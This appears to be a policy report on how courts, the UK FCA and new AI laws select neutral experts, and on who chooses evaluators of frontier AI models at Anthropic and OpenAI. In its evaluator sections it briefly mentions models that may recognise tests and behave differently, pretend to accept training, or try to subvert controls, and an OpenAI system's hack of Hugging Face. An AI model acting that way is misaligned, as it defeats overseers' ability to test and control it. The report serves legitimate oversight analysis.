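The first was a lawsuit between Apple and Motorola. Posner asked the companies to agree on a neutral expert, but they couldn't. He nominated Sidak in February 2012, more than thirteen months after the lawsuit began, and Apple objected three days later. Sidak had taken public positions on a disputed question about patent licences and had written articles with Motorola's own expert. Posner called him "eminently qualified" but decided to look for someone else. He ordered the companies' experts to nominate two candidates within a week, and threatened to question them and the lawyers in court if they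 failed. The companies then produced a nominee, but the new expert never filed a report. Posner had noted that the two sides' damages estimates differed by a factor of 140. He found both sides' damages testimony inadmissible and dismissed the case.

In the second case, Brandeis University was suing several food companies. Posner nominated Sidak early, and nobody objected. Posner's instructions dealt in advance with many of the problems that worry other judges. He would talk to the expert about substance only with the parties' lawyers present, and would preside when they questioned the expert before trial. Each side would pay half the bill. Posner forwarded Sidak's invoices with an order to pay within a week. Sidak and a team of economists worked for about a month and produced a 120-page report. Posner's ruling on the parties' experts did not mention it, and Sidak does not know whether the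 report made any difference.

Sidak concludes that timing is critical. Early on, the parties don't know what they want a neutral expert to say. Later they have settled on a theory, and each will fight for a "neutral" who resembles its own witness. By then, he suggests, they would agree on a nominee only if each thought the other had made a mistake. This is plausible and fits what other judges have said about noticing the need too late, but two cases are weak evidence for it. Apple and Motorola were suing each other in several countries and could afford to fight over everything. Apple's objection also had some merit, and might have been just as strong in the first week of the case.

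Sidak sells expert testimony for a living, so he has an interest in seeing more of these appointments. He estimates that a neutral report will cost less than a tenth of what the parties spend on outside lawyers. He acknowledges that Posner had to do extra work, partly because a neutral expert has no lawyer to protect them from aggressive questioning.

Few other judges followed Posner's practice, at least in appointing economists. By March 2013, Sidak could find only five publicly reported cases in which other judges had used a neutral economist, apart from one then under way in New York. In one of the five, the parties' damages estimates ran from zero to $6.1 billion. Posner also found a scientist for the Brandeis case through CASE, the AAAS referral service, so fourteen years after its launch the service could still supply names to a judge who wanted them.

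### A regulator that can order a review

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. If it has concerns about a firm, it can order a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The FCA decides what the review will cover, such as the firm's controls against money laundering or whether it has given customers bad advice. The firm pays for the review.

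The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to choose the reviewer. Usually the firm proposes a candidate and, if the FCA approves, signs the contract. Alternatively, the FCA hires the reviewer itself, after checking for conflicts of interest and sometimes inviting bids.

| Year to the end of March | Reviews ordered | Firm chose, FCA approved | FCA chose | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
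| 2024 | 83 | 66 | 17 | £38.3 million |
| 2025 | 47 | 41 | 6 | £44.7 million |
| 2026 | 31 | 26 | 5 | £47.6 million |

The FCA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* and *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-2025* give the figures for the first two years. The FCA later cancelled five of the 83 reviews. In the four years before that, it ordered 58, 67, 37 and 45 after cancellations, so the number varies a lot and the recent fall may not last. The costs in the table are not comparable, because until the latest year the FCA reported what firms had spent on all reviews during the year, and it now reports the full cost of those that finished. The 19 reviews that finished in the latest year cost £2.5 million on average.

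Firms selected the reviewer in 133 of the 161 cases in the table, or 83%. In April to June 2026, the FCA ordered eight more reviews and selected none of the reviewers. Insurance has been an exception. In the year to March 2025, the FCA chose the reviewer for five of the six insurers it had reviewed and for one of three insurance intermediaries, according to a freedom-of-information reply (FOI2026/01202). It chose no reviewers in any other industry that year.

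Most skilled persons are therefore not fully neutral experts, because the firm has picked them and some may hope it will hire them again for other work. But the firm can't decide whether a review happens, narrow the questions, or keep the result from the FCA. If it consults several reviewers and picks the most sympathetic one, the FCA can still reject that choice. How much protection this power gives depends on how often the FCA uses it, which the published figures do not show.

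Skilled-person reviews are routine for the FCA but not for the firms it oversees, because there are tens of thousands of them. Reviewers take part far more often than firms do. Eleven organisations did all 31 reviews in the latest year, so they had a reputation with the FCA to protect as well as clients to please. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the scheme as one possible model for AI.

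### Which features go with use

| Setting | What happens by default | Who selects | Who pays | Stakes | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US federal civil case | Each side hires its own expert | Each party | Each party | Varied | Little for the judge |
| German civil case | The court's expert reports | The judge, or the parties if they agree | A party in advance, the loser in the end | Varied | High for certified experts |
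| Smaller English civil case | One expert on each issue | The parties jointly, or a method the court sets | Both parties | Low | High for common types of claim |
| Rubin's asbestos cases | A court expert if the doctors disagree | The judge | The parties, under Rule 706 | Substantial for each plaintiff | High |
| Breast implant panel | None: the judge set up a special panel | The judge, with a committee's help | Cost spread over thousands of lawsuits | Billions of dollars in total | Very high |
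| Posner's Brandeis case | None: the judge nominated an expert early | The judge | Half from each side | Substantial | Little, but the judge was committed to the idea |
| FCA skilled-person review | The firm must accept a review if the FCA orders one | Usually the firm, with FCA approval | The firm | High for the firm | High for reviewers |

Wherever a neutral or supervised expert did the work, someone with authority over the parties could start the process without waiting for them to ask. American judges have that authority too, so authority alone can't be enough. Germany, England and Rubin's courtroom also had a standing rule or habit, so judges didn't have to justify each appointment as extraordinary. Pointer and Posner had no such rule, but Pointer had an unusually strong reason to make the effort, and Posner had believed in neutral experts for nearly two decades.

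Repeated use seems to help because the work of finding experts and setting up a procedure is spread over many cases. Judging by the New York doctors' panel, though, repetition does little unless someone also makes the appointments. The parties pay almost everywhere in the table, so party payment doesn't distinguish the places that use neutral experts from those that don't, although the way the court collects the money may. Low stakes don't distinguish them either, since neutral experts were used in the implant litigation, which involved billions. High stakes do seem to make parties fight harder for their own experts, as in England's larger cases.

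These are only a few cases, and most are here because somebody used a neutral expert and then wrote about it. Judges who tried Rubin's method and gave up would be much harder to find. The settings also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Germany has professional judges who gather evidence themselves, England has almost no civil juries, and the FCA can take away a firm's permission to do business. The rules may also result from attitudes rather than cause them, because a legal profession that already accepts neutral experts will find it easier to make them the default. England is the best evidence against this possibility, since its lawyers resisted the change and much of it took effect anyway. But Woolf's reforms altered so much else at the same time that nobody can say what the expert rules would have done alone.

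## Who chooses the evaluators of AI models today?

The FCA lets most firms pick their own reviewer, but it decides whether a review happens and what it covers. AI developers have more control than these firms. In the voluntary arrangements in place in December 2026, the developer decides whether to allow an outside evaluation, invites the evaluator, negotiates the questions, and may remove confidential material from the report. The terms improved for evaluators over the year, and at least one evaluator has used them to publicly disagree with a developer.

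### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. OpenAI chose the testers and offered to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, though some declined payment. The company said that payment never depended on the results. Some testers ran their own experiments on early versions of a model, others reviewed OpenAI's methods, and experts in fields such as biology tried the model and filled in surveys.

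The contract excerpts let a tester publish for noncommercial research, but only after OpenAI had approved the draft in writing. OpenAI said it checked drafts for accuracy and for confidential information, which included the output of any unreleased model, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. On a literal reading, a tester whose draft OpenAI rejected could not disclose what the contract said about rejection. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published reports after such a review, but OpenAI did not say how many drafts it had changed or refused. It could keep an unfavorable report from being published, much as a litigant can choose not to call an expert whose opinion is unhelpful.

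### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

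Anthropic selected METR but does not pay it. METR is funded mostly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units developers charge by for use of their models. METR writes its own reports. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions, and METR can tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions.

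These terms were soon tested by a hard case. On 5 November, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate depends heavily on the method. One measure gave 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times with other developers' models included.

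Readers mostly can't see the evidence behind this uncertain estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its purpose was to protect secrets that might help its competitors move faster. That may well be true, since rivals would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But even a narrow right to redact can remove most of the evidence when the question itself concerns trade secrets. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered, and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

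METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote publicly that one part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR reviewed the same part of a later report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator chosen by the developer can therefore publish unwelcome findings, though these were fairly mild. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

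Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

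### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's pledge by promising employee-level access too. Later in September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the developer should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. An embedded assessor is supposed to be an outsider with access similar to an employee's, but OpenAI uses the term for something more limited.

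Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the six weeks. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

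Transluce controls its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce finds the worst behaviour in that model, the finding will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public.

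Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This confirmation rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives the company some control over what Apollo can report from its employees.

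METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI picked the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR had recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitors, the systems meant to catch misbehaving models, and the two have preliminarily agreed to do another such test.

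Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has an unusual incentive when the developer it evaluates might buy it, even if it has already refused once.

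OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. This practice comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually give the manufacturer time to fix it. Delay makes sense when an assessor finds a way to defeat a model's safeguards, since publishing it would help attackers, but the case for delay is weaker when the finding is about the company's past conduct.

Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

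### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it has four points covering internal controls, outside assessment and review by a committee of each company's board. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

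The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", as the White House put it (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

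The companies hire the auditors, so they choose them. The quoted commitments do not require the government to approve the choice or the auditor to publish a report. "Monitor model safety" could mean anything from sitting in on training runs to testing a public chatbot once a month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no date by which they must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor very little to look at, and still meet the hiring deadline. The accord has no stated penalty for a company that hires nobody, though it would face embarrassment and an annoyed administration, which may matter to companies that want government contracts.

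Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators and have linked them to the accord, so they may need to do little more. Reuters names no auditors for the other four. Google and Meta at least have some experience with outside evaluators, because both took part in a METR pilot earlier in the year.

### Evaluators that governments pay

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models at public expense, and developers neither select them nor employ their staff. They are the closest equivalent to a neutral expert in court. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry, so it is more independent of any one developer than of the industry as a whole.

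But a government institute still needs the developer's help. A public model usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing it may show more about its safeguards than about what it could do without them. For this reason, OpenAI has given some outside testers versions with fewer safeguards. An institute also can't test an unreleased model unless someone gives it access. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, got access to unreleased models through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntarily in August 2024.

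In a reply published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with, citing its o3 model as an example. Assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. So a government institute can receive much the same invitation to test a model as a nonprofit. A judge who appoints an expert can order the parties to cooperate, and that power matters here at least as much as who pays the expert. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in the newsletter Transformer, gave a pessimistic account of how well public testing was working.

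| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI approves each draft |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, plus free tokens | METR, within the access Anthropic gives | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreed with Anthropic | Accenture has narrower rights than METR |
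| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce's funders, with computing from OpenAI | Negotiated, and OpenAI decides on further access | Transluce, after redactions, for released models only |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Each company and its auditor | No stated duty to publish |
| Government institutes testing unreleased models | The government | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access the developer grants | The institute, subject to any confidentiality terms |

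### How much time and access evaluators get

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, METR complained that it had been given less time to test the model than it had for the earlier o1. METR thought more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A rushed test is likely to understate what a model can do, because testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance.

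Giving evaluators more time just before release would not solve everything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm before it is released. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the one behind an OpenAI system's hack of Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the embedded work it recommends, but the argument seems right.

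Access improved in 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is a much better result than in November, perhaps because studying whether agents misbehave reveals fewer trade secrets than studying the speed of research.

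The amount of work remains small. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. If a year of one researcher's time costs £400,000 including overheads (a guess, but probably not an underestimate), the labour cost about £210,000. The FCA's skilled-person reviews that finished in the latest year cost £2.5 million on average, about twelve times as much, and many of the firms reviewed must be simpler to examine than a company training frontier AI models.

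### A small pool with many ties

METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders. They have to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as well as METR's own research. METR also partners with the UK institute, which has helped fund it, and earns a little from advising the European AI Office. A government that wants a second opinion on METR's work may therefore have already relied on METR's help in forming its own view.

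METR also has personal ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as conflicted, and thinks METR could not meet that standard. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

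METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against the charge that it can't be independent. The concern that Anthropic could withdraw access is harder to answer. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need access for future evaluations, which gives it a reason to be tactful. Murrie and colleagues found that experts leaned towards the side that had hired them even though they all earned the same rate, so refusing payment may remove less of the pressure than one would hope.

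Another dispute concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI causing a catastrophe. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both grew out of the movement. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the rule stated on its website doesn't mention investors.

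Because of these links, some people expect evaluators from this background to go easy on Anthropic, since several of its founders had ties to the same movement. Others expect these evaluators to exaggerate the danger, because they believed in it before they saw any particular model. An evaluator could do both, by trusting Anthropic's intentions too much and overestimating the danger of its technology. But shared beliefs are weak evidence about whether any particular finding is right, and many of the people who learned how to test AI were among those who worried about it early.

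Evaluators from outside this circle have other conflicts. Anthropic pays Accenture, which did not grow out of effective altruism, for the evaluation, and the two companies have partnered since 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to businesses. A developer in late 2026 can choose between nonprofits whose staff know its staff socially and commercial firms that want its business. Evaluators with the necessary skills and neither kind of tie are harder to find.

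### Why developers want to choose

Developers give three main reasons for controlling who gets access to their models and what information those people can release. The first is security. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security and confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. This concern is reasonable, because someone who copied a model's files or learned how to defeat its safeguards could do far more harm than a careless expert in a lawsuit.

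Trade secrets are another reason. Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. The small pool of evaluators makes this worry more serious. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn one company's methods in October and visit its rival in December. OpenAI's terms sensibly include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Courts have the same problem with experts who see confidential documents, and usually restrict who may see them.

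The third reason is competence. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to accept its training. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Sometimes outsiders lack the equipment. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its openly released gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm. It ran the experiments itself because it thought few organisations outside the major developers could, then asked outsiders to review the methods and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and recorded why it rejected the rest.

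All three reasons support letting a developer object to an unsuitable evaluator more strongly than they support letting it choose among suitable ones. German litigants can object to a court's expert for bias but are not entitled to choose a replacement, and the FCA sometimes appoints the reviewer who examines a bank's confidential records. Competence is the strongest of the three reasons for now, because there are so few qualified evaluators that someone who knows the field less well than the developer could easily choose a bad one.

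## Do new laws oblige AI developers to use neutral evaluators?

New laws mostly do not oblige AI developers to use neutral evaluators. Of the four main state laws passed in the United States in 2026, only Illinois's requires developers to have an outside audit, and it lets them choose the auditor. California and Connecticut have set out to create officially approved evaluators, but no developer has to use one. Bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026.

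The table sorts these laws by what they do about evaluators. It also includes the European Union's code of practice and an older New York City law on hiring software.

| Law or code | Does a public body approve the evaluators? | Is an evaluation compulsory? | Who selects the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Yes, it will designate IVOs | No | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | It registers auditors without endorsing them | No | The developer |
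| Connecticut HB 5222 | Yes, up to five IVOs | No | The developer, from the approved IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer |
| EU code of practice | No, but the code sets qualifications | Yes for developers that sign, with two exceptions | The developer |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Yes, for the hiring tools it covers | The employer or the tool's vendor |

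### California's evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 together in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

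The law then states that nobody has to engage an IVO to develop or operate an AI model in California. It also offers developers little reward for engaging one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more. In the first, a developer could have defended itself against an injury claim by showing that its model was certified when the injury happened. In the next, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators later removed the presumption too. Either version would probably have led developers to use the IVOs, but it would also have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. People injured by a badly checked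 model would then have found it harder to win compensation.

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with California law unless they have registered with the state. Under the conditions given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who, as the company's employee, was responsible for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Payment by the audited company does not in itself count as a conflict of interest. The auditor must list any material gaps in access or evidence in a report to the company, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

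An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could join the company the week after signing the report. That weakens the law, because an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to be lenient even if the audit fee is fixed.

The two laws may still make it easier to find a competent evaluator, to remove a dishonest one, and to pass a later law that requires evaluations. But demand for IVOs will have to come from elsewhere, such as from customers or insurers who insist on them.

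### Connecticut's incentive

Connecticut passed its own IVO scheme in May 2026 as part of HB 5222, a consumer protection bill. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and developers can ask one of them to verify a model.

Under the Act, each applicant to become an IVO proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Five IVOs could therefore have five different standards, and a developer could choose the IVO whose standard suited it best. This gives IVOs a larger role than Fathom, an organisation that promotes them, describes when it says they assess whether products meet "safety standards set by the state".

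A developer whose model is verified gets evidence it can use in court. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about a household chemical, and someone who followed it sues for $10 million. The developer can show that an approved IVO had checked the model for this kind of harm and found the risk acceptable. The court can take the verification into account, but it doesn't have to accept that the developer was careful.

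To use invented numbers, if the verification cut the developer's chance of losing from 50% to 40%, it would save the developer $1 million on average in that case. A developer that expects one such lawsuit every ten years would gain about $100,000 a year, which is less than the probable labour cost of METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, while one that expects ten a year would gain $10 million a year. The incentive should therefore be strongest for companies whose products often lead to injury claims, and weak for a developer whose main danger is a catastrophe that has never happened.

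The Act limits the benefit in several ways:

- **Type of case.** The evidence is admissible only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage. The pilot also covers privacy harms, but a developer can't use its verification to defend a lawsuit that is only about privacy.
- **State enforcement.** The developer can't use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.
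- **Bad conduct.** A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. That is how the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) reads the provision, although the wording of the Act is less clear.

Even without the Act, courts often admit evidence that a defendant took precautions, so the Act may give developers more certainty but little more protection.

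The Act has a good safeguard against lenient IVOs. The department can withdraw its approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the IVO was supposed to check for, and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. This gives an IVO that wants to stay in business some reason to be strict. The strength of that incentive depends on how often harm comes to light and whether the department has the staff to investigate. The legislature told the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations".

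The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after it begins. The evaluation may cover how many companies took part, and that number would be some of the first evidence on whether developers use approved evaluators when they don't have to.

Other states are at an earlier stage. Kalkar and colleagues report that Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful, and that an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them.

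### Who selects the auditor in Illinois?

Neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI models requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates wanted this requirement in both states, but it was dropped. Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026.

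From January 2028, section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party" to perform the audit. The developer therefore chooses the auditor, signs the contract and pays the fee, and the section does not require the state to approve the choice. By contrast, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority lets most firms propose their own reviewer but can reject the proposal.

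The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit then works as follows:

1. **The developer writes a safety framework.** It must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon.
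2. **The developer hires an auditor.** The auditor must be competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The fee can't depend on the findings.
3. **The auditor gets access.** The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
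4. **The auditor reports.** The report states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses its internal controls and discloses the auditor's conflicts of interest.
5. **The developer publishes the report.** It has 30 days to post a summary and a copy, after removing trade secrets and information that could endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

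Unlike a litigant with an unhelpful expert, an Illinois developer has to publish an unfavorable audit. But it can hire a different auditor the following year, and an auditor who wants to keep the work will know that. The ban on a financial interest doesn't remove this incentive, because the Act expressly allows payment. Redaction could also matter a great deal, since the copy the developer must send to the state is redacted. METR's November report on Anthropic showed how much evidence a company can remove while leaving the conclusions unchanged.

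The audit also covers only whether the developer has complied with section 10, which mainly means publishing a framework, following it and reporting honestly. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or decide whether it is safe. A developer that promises less in its framework will find it easier to comply. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, and each large developer must disclose, when it releases a new model, how far outsiders were involved. A developer could apparently meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that no outsiders took part.

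*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), a newspaper column, objects that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. No board licenses or disciplines these auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against its written policies but lack experience with advanced models, and the specialist evaluators have the opposite problem. The columnists founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession, but their description of the gap seems right.

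They overstate the Act's prohibition when they write that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with developers and that the Act forbids these. The Act forbids a financial interest, which is narrower. METR might well qualify to audit Anthropic, though a lawyer could argue that its free tokens count as a financial interest. Accenture might have more difficulty because of its sales partnership with Anthropic.

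Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity will probably worry developers more than the fine. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law, so they presumably don't expect the audit to hurt them much.

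### The EU's code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with evaluators.

Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and must be able to protect confidential information. The developer appoints them and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

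A developer may go without an outside evaluator in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. This sensibly avoids repeating expensive tests for a minor update, but the developer itself makes the comparison. The second is when the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

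With so few qualified evaluators, a developer might search in good faith for four weeks and find them all busy. It might also find nobody because it offered too little access or freedom to publish. The developer has to justify the exception in its report to the AI Office, which could ask what terms it offered evaluators. How well this works will depend on how carefully the AI Office reads the reports.

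The AI Act contains a stronger power than the code. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do this. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert appointed this way would be a neutral expert in the full sense. But the Commission has to decide in each case to use the power, as an American judge does under Rule 706.

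### Proposals in Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Kalkar and colleagues write that, under that version, an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department would assess each large developer every six months. The bill would create an official list of evaluators and require developers to use one of them, and none of the state laws does both.

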